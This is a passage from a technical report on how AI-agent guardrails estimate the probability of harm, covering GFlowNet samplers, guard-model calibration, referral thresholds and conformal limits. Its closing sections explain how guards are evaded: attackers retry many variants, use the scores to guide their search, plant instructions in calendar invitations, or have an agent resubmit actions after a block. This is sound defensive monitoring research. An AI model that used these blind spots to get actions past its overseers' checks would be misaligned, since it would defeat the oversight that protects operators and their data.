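The error is the $L_1$ distance, based on absolute differences between the sampled and target distributions, in units of $10^{-5}$ for the first two grids and $10^{-6}$ for the last. On the 256 × 256 grid, the Teacher nearly halved the error. But on the smallest grid, replaying high-scoring samples found all 676 of the best cells and still had twice the error of plain training. In four dimensions, the Teacher found 15 times as many of the best cells as plain training but did not measurably reduce the error. So a sampler that discovers theft once during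 training can still give it the wrong probability when training is finished.

Malek and colleagues use a simpler reward for the second network, the score plus a multiple of the first network's loss. Their method matched or slightly beat adaptive teachers on three grids, though the differences were within the variation between runs. The differences were much larger when the task was to generate balanced strings of parentheses. From 16,000 samples of length 48, plain training produced 54 distinct valid strings, adding a second network that searched for novelty produced 35, and adding the loss-guided one produced 7,553. At length 24, however, plain training produced 15,309 distinct strings and the loss-guided method only 7,770. A method that prevents collapse can therefore reduce the number of distinct strings when plain training would not have collapsed.

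The method of Dall'Antonia and colleagues trains the second network to avoid objects that already have enough probability, so it searches only among those whose probability, times the learned normalizer, is below a fraction $\alpha$ of their score. They used $\alpha = 0.2$ in several experiments. With the collapsed sampler, this rule would exclude backup and test, leaving theft as the only target. On grids, the method reached an accurate distribution faster than adaptive teachers, and among about $10^{13}$ short protein fragments it found roughly ten times as many with high predicted activity against microbes.

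At $\alpha = 0.2$, the second network would stop searching for theft once the sampler gave theft a probability of about 0.4 percent, a fifth of what it should be. The guardrail's average would then be 0.017, still low enough to allow the copy, so the main training loss would have to raise theft's probability the rest of the way. Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same objects, the expected gradient pushes the second one towards everything else. However, this gradient does not identify which of the countless other texts is a plausible explanation.

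Epistemic exploration uses the sampler's own uncertainty to guide its search. In *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025) attached an epinet to a GFlowNet, so that a random index changes which paths it prefers. On an 8 × 8 grid, this method found all four corner modes within 100,000 paths, while plain training stayed near the start. The benefit was smaller on larger grids, where the error fell from 40 to 36 units at 64 × 64 and from 9.74 to 9.13 at 128 × 128. In the parentheses task at length 32, the number of distinct valid strings rose from 120 to 135.

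### Misleading measures of success

Researchers often judge GFlowNets by how many high-scoring objects they find, or by the average score of their samples. Da Silva and colleagues show that both measures can favor a sampler that provably samples from the wrong distribution. They removed a constraint from two popular training methods, so that the resulting samplers drew each object with probability proportional to its score times an arbitrary learned factor. These samplers found more high-scoring objects than a correctly trained GFlowNet. They also reached 100 percent on a common "accuracy" measure, which compares the average score of the samples with the average under exact sampling, while the correctly trained GFlowNet reached 94 percent on one task and 81 percent on another. FCS ranked the methods correctly.

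Some failures come from the network itself, so better exploration cannot fix them. Da Silva and colleagues constructed graph problems where a standard graph network cannot tell two possible next steps apart. When the correct probabilities were 10 and 90 percent, the network could only choose each step half the time, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. A model that writes text does not have this limitation, but it might still fail to distinguish logs that call for different explanations. Hu and colleagues, who proved the bound that depends on coverage of training paths, describe the problem more generally by splitting the remaining imbalance into a part that the gradient can correct and a part that does not show up in the gradient. Under good coverage and some smoothness conditions, the error from the first part shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, while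 the error from the second remains.

Generalization is the main hope for large spaces, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio, 2024) found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on paths from another source, although the scores they implicitly learn are robust to such changes. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about every remedy that relies on a second network. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that larger spaces hurt generalization. In its experiments, mode coverage improved when several GFlowNets learned separate parts of the space and another divided probability among them. A guardrail could similarly train one sampler only on attacks, so that backups could not crowd theft out of its training.

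The results for exploration are weaker on causal graphs. Malek and colleagues compared three training methods on graphs with 5 to 13 variables, scoring how well each method's arrow probabilities separated real arrows from absent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No method was consistently best up to eight variables. The loss-guided method led from nine variables upward, but at 13 it scored 0.57, compared with 0.56 for plain training. Limited data may explain part of the weakness, because the scores compare the samples with the one graph that generated the data. Even so, the scores give little reason to trust the samples on problems of that size.

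### Overconfident posteriors from simulations

Amortized posteriors that learn from simulated pairs have the advantage that every simulated theft contributes to the loss. Even so, Joeri Hermans and colleagues reported in 2021 that all the simulation-based methods they tested, including neural posterior estimation, could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several separately trained posteriors gave more reliable results. Balanced training, a later correction, adds a penalty that tends to make posteriors too wide instead of too narrow.

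These corrections help with a missing explanation in different ways. If one of five samplers gives theft its correct probability of 2 percent and the others give it none, their average gives theft 0.4 percent. That is too little to change the decision if the guardrail uses the average directly, but it is enough for theft to appear within about 750 draws, after which the guardrail can weight it by its score. A penalty that widens the posterior may only move probability between backup and test if those are the only explanations the network has learned to produce.

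### Comparing ensembles with a long Monte Carlo run

The mode that an ensemble or local approximation can miss is a different setting of the predictor's weights. Fort and colleagues found that ensembles reach several such modes, but they did not have the exact posterior for comparison. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues obtained a much better reference by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern image and text classifiers, using hundreds of specialized processors. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape defined by the loss. It uses gradients to move the particle long distances, then accepts or rejects each move so that the samples approach the exact posterior.

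Deep ensembles made predictions closer to this reference than standard variational inference did, and about as close as a less compute-intensive sampling method did. This supports using several training runs instead of one Gaussian around a single solution. But the ensembles' predictions still differed from the reference, and agreement on predictions does not show that an ensemble gives each region of weights the correct probability.

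Even a long Monte Carlo run used as the reference can miss distant modes, because samplers that move locally may not reach them, as Jain and colleagues explain. Izmailov and colleagues found that one long run represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones, which is somewhat reassuring. They also found that the more faithful approximation of the posterior predicted surprisingly badly when the test data differed from the training data. So a closer approximation of the posterior over weights may not make a guardrail safer against new attacks if the prior or the training data are poor.

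### When reinforcement learning removes the explanation

A language model can lose an explanation even if its training succeeds completely. The usual post-training target multiplies the original model's probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward, so if the backup and theft explanations earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. But suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to explanations that conclude the copy is safe and 0 to those that conclude it isn't, because almost all similar copies in the training data were harmless. If the original model gives theft a probability of 2 percent, the target lowers it to about 0.7 percent at $\beta = 1$ and to about six in a billion at $\beta = 15$.

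A sampler that reproduced this target exactly would have no missing modes by the standards of GFlowNet research, because those compare its samples with its training target, but the guardrail would still miss theft. To detect the omission, the auditor has to compare the samples with the posterior, using the original prior and the likelihood of the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ or a reward that does not depend on the verdict would correct the target, but greater diversity in training would not.

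Imperfect optimization is a second source of error, as in the FlowRL test on three separated modes. When theft is missing from the sampled explanations, a developer can write a theft explanation by hand and compute its relative probability under the target. This shows whether the target gives theft little probability or the sampler failed to reach it.

### From grids and molecules to explanations of harm

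Failures on toy problems are better evidence about guardrails than successes are. If training can miss one of two equally good endings in a chain of 100 states, a low training loss is no reason to assume that it has found every plausible explanation. Success on a grid is weaker evidence because the researchers could list every cell, compute its exact score and know where the modes were, whereas nobody has such a list for explanations of an agent's behavior.

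Pretraining data includes text about data theft and planted instructions, so a pretrained language model may propose these explanations from the start, whereas an untrained policy on the chain has to reach the far end by chance. A language model would therefore plausibly need less exploration than the grid samplers. But this advantage may not survive fine-tuning, and the model may not give theft a suitable probability.

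Molecule and protein experiments also count the best-scoring objects, such as the top 0.01 percent, and most exploration methods favor high scores. A guardrail needs to find dangerous explanations even when their scores are low. The theft explanation scores 0.02, compared with 0.90 for a backup, but it matters because harm is so likely if it is true. A guardrail's second network should therefore look for explanations that are both undersampled and dangerous. With trajectory balance, this need not make the final sampler overestimate their probability.

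Image classifiers are further from the problem because their modes are in the weights $\theta$, not in explanations $z$. Kim and colleagues list language models as a future application of adaptive teachers, and da Silva and colleagues say they did not test natural language. The improvements in mode coverage reported above therefore justify trying these methods in a guardrail, but they don't measure how often the guardrail would miss an explanation of harm.

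### A short audit

1. Ask people who did not build the guardrail to list explanations that would change its decision. Group different wordings of the same explanation, and keep some kinds of attack out of the developer's sight.
2. Build a small version of the task in which every explanation has a known score. Compare the sampler with the exact posterior separately for each kind of explanation, including the rare ones.
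3. Simulate at least 1,000 cases, and more if attacks are rarer than 2 percent. Run the rank test and TARP with reference points that depend on the logs, and report the results for attacks separately.
4. Write explanations by hand and compute their probabilities relative to a common one, both under the sampler and under the intended posterior. If the sampler is far too low, check whether its training target is also too low.
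5. Stage at least 59 attacks of each important kind, or 299 where a 5 percent miss rate would be unacceptable. Draw enough samples that an exact sampler would almost certainly propose the true explanation.
6. Retrain from different starting points and with different exploration methods, then pool the explanations. Score any explanation that only one run finds, and if it is plausible, add it to the tests for all the others.
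7. If an explanation appears at its proper frequency but too few draws reveal it, increase the number of draws. If its frequency is far too low, change the training and repeat the audit with new attacks.

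## Checking whether the harm probabilities can be trusted for decisions

A guardrail that finds every plausible explanation can still misjudge how probable harm is. An operator who blocks when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.02 needs scores that are calibrated on their own traffic as well as on a benchmark. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from existing guard models. GFlowNets, ensembles and Laplace approximations have to do better than corrections to those models' scores that take little compute.

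### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. They rescaled the probabilities each model gives to its two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to add up to 1. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for prompts, from WildGuard, and 0.114 for responses, from MD-Judge. On one set of prompts, several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90 percent confidence. Calibration also varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation data and 0.681 on harmful requests from HarmBench.

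Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, made calibration worse. WildGuard's ECE on them was 0.349, although its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8 percent. That F1 score means at most 13.4 percent of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 0.21 of the 0.349 must come from underconfidence. WildGuard was usually right about these attacks but not confident enough, so a rule that referred doubtful verdicts to people would have sent people many correct verdicts.

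Some of the miscalibration arises because guards judge the prompt when they should judge the response. Llama-Guard3 gave a blank response a 63 percent chance of being safe after a safe prompt and 16 percent after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues found the same fault in newer guards. Moving the same safe response from a safe prompt to an unsafe one raised Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points and LLaDA-Guard's by 6.

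### Correcting the scores after training

Contextual calibration, unlike temperature scaling, needs no labeled data. It gives the guard an empty input and divides the guard's probabilities for real inputs by its probabilities for the empty one. For temperature scaling, Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the guards.

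| Guard model | Prompts, uncorrected | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Responses, uncorrected | Responses, temperature | Responses, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| MD-Judge | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 |

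The gains are small, and contextual calibration sometimes makes the probabilities much less accurate. The method assumes that an empty input is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. WildGuard gives an empty prompt a 99.5 percent chance of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt, which turns a harm probability of 0.01 into 0.67. This lowered WildGuard's ECE on the HarmBench requests from 0.063 to 0.001, because those requests are all harmful, but raised it on OpenAI's moderation data from 0.338 to 0.587. Most operators see far more harmless cases than harmful ones, so the method will probably raise their ECE too.

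### Training for better probabilities

A little supervised training can help more than either correction. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation data. ECE on the remaining examples fell from 0.16–0.24 to 0.035–0.053. On XSTest, which the models had not trained on, it was 0.068–0.119.

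Reinforcement learning, which let the models reason before answering, usually gave higher accuracy but left the ECE on the moderation data between 0.107 and 0.122. By the time such a model writes its verdict, its reasoning has already determined the answer, so the verdict word gets a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training to adjust the verdict word's probability directly, which lowered the ECE by up to 0.09 without losing accuracy.

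Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards and found that LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.0875, though Llama Guard 3 was close at 0.0951. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across datasets. Lek and colleagues also found that LLaDA-Guard gave few wrong verdicts with confidence above 90 percent, while Qwen3Guard gave substantially more.

Log loss can also detect confident mistakes. It averages $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave to the correct label, so a wrong verdict at 99.99 percent confidence has a loss of 9.2 nats. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 must therefore make much more extreme mistakes than you would expect from its ECE. LLaDA-Guard's log loss is 0.33.

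*ProbGuard* predicts early in a response whether the rest will be unsafe. To train it, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model finish each partial response 16 times and a judge model label the results. The guard learned to predict the share labeled unsafe from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This is a form of amortization because one pass replaces 16 continuations, but the uncertainty is about what the model will write, not why an action might be harmful.

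Across three language models and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard's average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.131 for the best alternative. According to the paper's abstract, ProbGuard was best calibrated in all nine settings, but in one of them ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 0.094 against 0.099.

The comparison favors ProbGuard because the same judge supplied both its training targets and the test answers. On one dataset, the judge flagged 94.4 percent of unsafe responses and 5.8 percent of safe ones. If 1 percent of continuations were unsafe and these error rates held, the judge would flag 6.7 percent. ProbGuard would then overstate the risk nearly sevenfold even if it matched the judge perfectly.

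### Calibration in unfamiliar formats

A guard can see the same theft in a user's request, a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on three benchmarks whose formats or safety policies were new to their own model. Every public guard whose probabilities they could measure had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.30 on at least one benchmark.

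They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,000 cases, most of them rewritten in several formats. Their loss compares the model's confidence in one format with the probability it assigns to the correct label in the others, and penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. They also tried three alternatives to this loss, including Thermometer, in which a second network sets the temperature.

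| Calibration method | ECE, agent logs | ECE, agent logs with a policy | ECE, conversations with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.264 | 0.381 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.098 |
| Thermometer | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| UniGuard's loss | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

F1 was almost the same in every row, about 66 percent on agent logs. The best-calibrated version was therefore still often wrong, but its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

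Calibration greatly reduced the share of cases the model referred to reviewers. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that let the model decide at least 80 percent of development cases on its own. On new benchmarks, the model cleared that threshold in only 34 to 42 percent of cases when trained without their calibration loss, compared with 73 to 78 percent when trained with it. Without such calibration, a threshold that looks workable in testing could send most real cases to reviewers.

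ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, Pham and colleagues report 0.045, while Lek and colleagues report 0.288. Lek and colleagues used the strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, and this may explain part of the difference.

### What an average calibration error hides

A useless guard can have an excellent ECE. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a guard that always reports zero risk has an ECE of 0.001, far better than that of any guard above. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, is also 0.001. Log loss reveals the problem because it is infinite if any harmful action gets a probability of zero.

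Grouping can hide errors near the threshold. With ten groups of equal width, every harm score from 0 to 0.1 falls into the same group. Suppose half the actions score 0.01 and are harmful 3 percent of the time, while the other half score 0.03 and are harmful 1 percent of the time. The average score and the harm rate are both 2 percent, so the ECE is zero. But an operator with a threshold of 0.02 would allow the riskier half and block the safer half. An auditor should use narrow groups around the threshold and report harmful cases separately.

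### From the benchmark to real traffic

A harm probability also depends on how common harm is. Suppose half of the cases in a benchmark are harmful, and 90 percent of those that score 0.9 are harmful. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. If only one real action in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm at that score are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.009$$

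so the probability is also about 0.009. More than 99 percent of the actions with this score would be harmless. The calculation assumes that only the mix changes, so that harmful cases score as they did in the benchmark and harmless ones do too. The next table applies it to other scores.

| Calibrated score when half the cases are harmful | Probability when 1 in 100 is harmful | Probability when 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
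|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

To block actions whose true probability of harm is at least 0.02, the operator would set the threshold on the benchmark score at about 0.67 if one action in 100 is harmful, and 0.953 if one in 1,000 is. The base rate may differ greatly between kinds of action, so the operator should estimate it separately for copies to unknown servers and for routine refunds.

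Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. It never moves a score across one half, so it can't turn 0.9 into 0.009. The correction requires adding a constant to the log-odds, which is easy with LLaDA-Guard because its probability formula explicitly assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. For a base rate of one in 1,000, the operator adds $\ln(0.001/0.999)$, or about −6.9, to the guard's log-odds.

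### How many harmless cases are enough

Suppose an operator checks $n$ randomly chosen actions that the guardrail allowed and finds no harm. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one allowed action in 1,000 is harmful, the operator needs

$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05$$

which requires about 3,000 cases. If one of them turns out harmful, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without harm.

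Someone also has to find out whether each action did harm. A theft that nobody discovers for six months would count as harmless in a check after one month.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the guard works when harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that allows everything has a 74 percent chance of passing. To show that the guard catches thefts, the operator needs to test it on cases that contain thefts, such as the staged attacks used to look for missing explanations.

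### The methods side by side

The broadest direct comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), tested 19 methods on photographs, including deep ensembles, last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling. To test how well the methods detect unfamiliar inputs, the study mixed ordinary photographs with distorted ones. The Mahalanobis method did best, but it had been tuned on exactly that kind and strength of distortion, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. A guardrail detector tuned on known attacks could likewise lose its advantage on new ones.

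Most methods predicted which answers were wrong about as well as an ordinary network, scoring within 0.014 of it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two methods that learn a distribution over class probabilities were much better at predicting their own errors. When the network could decline to answer its most uncertain cases, most methods were within 0.03 of each other, and those two lost their advantage because they made more errors overall.

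Mucsányi and colleagues also split the entropy of each prediction into the aleatoric and epistemic parts described earlier. For all 12 methods that allow this split, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. They estimate that the data alone would account for a correlation of at most 0.45. A referral rule based on the epistemic part would therefore pick mostly the same cases as one based on the aleatoric.

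Simple methods also do well in comparisons on language models. In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, temperature scaling came close to the best Bayesian adapters on multiple-choice questions. Those tests did not measure harm or referral.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) comes closest to testing referral for guard models. It adds a second model that predicts whether the guard's verdict is correct, and uses three guards and 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. On average, the guards were right in 58 to 69 percent of cases and missed 46 to 59 percent of the harmful ones. The table shows how many verdicts an operator could accept if they referred the rest.

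| Error rate among accepted verdicts | Share of verdicts accepted, best method for each guard |
|---|---|
| 31 to 42 percent | 100 percent |
| At most 15 percent | 38 to 52 percent |
| At most 10 percent | 24 to 36 percent |

The second model's scores ranked verdicts usefully but were poorly calibrated as probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.206 at best. A small network that used only a numerical summary of each text ranked verdicts almost as well as the best fine-tuned language model. GPT-5.4, given ten examples, identified wrong verdicts better than either. It improved accuracy by up to 26 percentage points but returned only a verdict, so an operator could not rank cases by its confidence.

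These error rates count a missed harm and a false alarm equally. Suppose an operator accepts verdicts with a 10 percent error rate, and a fifth of the errors are missed harms, which is 2 percent of accepted verdicts. If a missed harm is fifty times as bad as a block, the expected loss from missed harms alone is $0.02 \times 50 = 1$ per accepted verdict, the same as from blocking every action. An operator should therefore rank "allow" verdicts separately, by the probability that they are wrong.

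The next table summarizes the evidence for each method. "None found" means that the studies discussed here include no such test.

| Method | Object of uncertainty | Cost | Best evidence | Test on guard decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None beyond the original score | One fitted number | Nearly matches Bayesian adapters on multiple-choice questions | Small gains for most guards |
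| Deep ensemble | Weights of the predictor | Several training runs, one pass per member | Lowest calibration error on strongly distorted images | None found for copies of one guard |
| Laplace-LoRA | Weights near one solution | One training run plus curvature estimates | Inconsistent, with an ECE from 0.05 to 0.41 on one question set | None found |
| GFlowNet | Explanation | Long training, several samples per case | Close to the exact posterior on small causal graphs | None found |
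| Amortized inference from simulations | Explanation or answer | Many simulated cases, then a quick pass | ECE on a broad exam fell from 0.281 to 0.112 | None found |
| ProbGuard | Rest of the response | 16 continuations per training case, then one pass | Average ECE of 0.037 against its own judge | Stopped almost all jailbreaks in six kinds of attack |
| Separate correctness model | Whether the guard's verdict is right | One extra model call | Useful ranking on unseen datasets | 24 to 36 percent of verdicts accepted at 10 percent error |

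None of the direct comparisons includes a sampler of explanations. A fair test would give a GFlowNet guardrail, an ensemble and a temperature-scaled guard the same logs, computing budget and number of referrals, then count the harms each allowed.

### Setting a threshold and a referral band

With a reliable probability $p$, an operator can derive the thresholds from the costs of errors. Let harm cost $H$, a block $B$ and a review $r$, and suppose the reviewer misses a share $m$ of harmful actions but never blocks a harmless one. The expected losses are

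$$\text{allow: } pH \qquad \text{block: } B \qquad \text{refer: } r + p\,\big[(1-m)B + mH\big]$$

Referral has the lowest loss when $p$ lies between

$$\frac{r}{(1-m)(H-B)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{B-r}{(1-m)B + mH}$$

provided the first number is smaller than the second. If it isn't, the operator should never refer and should block above $B/H$. The table uses $H = 50$ and $B = 1$, as before, and a review cost of 0.2.

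| Harmful actions the reviewer misses | Allow below | Refer between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.004 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 percent | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 30 percent | 0.006 | 0.006 and 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 50 percent | 0.008 | 0.008 and 0.031 | 0.031 |

The reviewer's skill mainly affects the upper limit. The guardrail should send the database copy, with a harm probability of 0.032, to the reviewer if the reviewer misses 30 percent of harmful actions, but block it if the reviewer misses half. The operator can measure this miss rate by slipping staged thefts into the review queue.

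The band also depends on the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a benchmark score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of 0.009, which puts the action in the table's review band rather than the block band.

The band should apply only where a review can resolve the doubt, as it can for the database copy but not for the refunds. A method that could reliably tell these cases apart would have an advantage over temperature scaling, even if it were no better calibrated.

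### What a conformal threshold adds

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labeled cases and do not require the scores to be calibrated. Suppose an operator has $n$ harmful cases that played no part in training, and $k(t)$ of them score below a threshold $t$. The operator picks the highest $t$ for which

$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

The chance that the next harmful case scores below $t$, and so gets through, is then at most $\epsilon$. With 99 harmful cases and $\epsilon = 0.05$, at most four of them may score below $t$. The proof uses only the order of the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in that order.

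*Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends this from misses to other losses, such as the money lost in a theft. The loss must have an upper limit and must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. For each threshold, the method sums the observed losses, adds one worst-case loss, and divides by $n+1$. It then picks the least cautious threshold that keeps the result within the allowed average.

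*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) combines a conformal threshold with two of the methods compared above. It uses temperature scaling to adjust each risk score and disagreement between predictions to measure uncertainty. It then applies the conformal threshold to the predicted chance of a collision to decide whether to reject an action.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A guard with random scores could satisfy it by blocking about 95 percent of all actions, including harmless ones. Better scores let the operator meet the same limit with fewer blocks, so the number of blocks at a given limit would be another fair way to compare a posterior method with one that needs less compute.

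The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of harmful cases the operator might have collected. With 99 cases and four misses, about one set in ten gives a threshold that misses more than 8 percent of harmful actions. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of harm, so if 4 percent of harmful cases involve instructions planted in calendar invitations, the guard could miss every one of them and still satisfy it. Separate thresholds for each kind of attack would fix this, but each would need its own labeled cases, at least 19 to limit misses to 5 percent.

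The assumption most likely to fail is that future cases resemble past ones. The threshold that Pham and colleagues chose on development cases relied on a similar assumption, although it was not conformal. Without their calibration loss, the share of cases the model decided by itself fell by about half on new benchmarks, compared with only a slight drop when the loss was used. Attackers make this problem harder because they change their behavior in response to the guard.

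### Inputs chosen to make the guard confidently wrong

Calibration is measured as an average over many cases, but an attacker needs only one mistake by the guard. If a guard allows one harmful variant in 1,000, an attacker who tries 3,000 independent variants has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can see the scores may need far fewer attempts, because each score shows whether the last change helped.

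The same selection can happen without an attacker when an agent proposes a new action after each block. An action that passes on the tenth attempt was selected for its low score, so it is more likely to have been allowed by mistake than an action with the same score that passes on the first attempt. An auditor should therefore check calibration separately for actions that followed a block.

Uncertainty estimates don't remove the problem, because an attacker can search for inputs that get both a low harm score and low uncertainty. Ensembles make the search harder only if their members make different mistakes, and in the reward-model experiments, members shared many mistakes. Logs that make theft look improbable could mislead even a sampler that normally proposes theft as an explanation.

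Huang and colleagues' guard, ProbGuard, did well against six published kinds of jailbreak. Without a guard, the jailbreaks succeeded 54 percent of the time on one set of harmful requests and 38 percent on another. ProbGuard cut both rates to below 1 percent, while Llama Guard 3 cut them to 3.7 and 1.2 percent. However, these attacks were designed to defeat the language model, and an attack aimed at ProbGuard would be a stricter test.

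Operators can make the search harder by hiding scores, limiting repeated attempts and treating a series of similar blocked actions as a sign of an attack. They can also use evidence that neither the agent nor the attacker can write, such as an independent record of who owns the outside server.

Random checks are necessary too, because a rule that refers only uncertain cases will never refer a confident mistake. If an operator reviews a random 1 percent of the actions the guardrail confidently allows, an attacker who exploits the same weakness 300 times has a 95 percent chance of being reviewed at least once, but a single theft has only a 1 percent chance.
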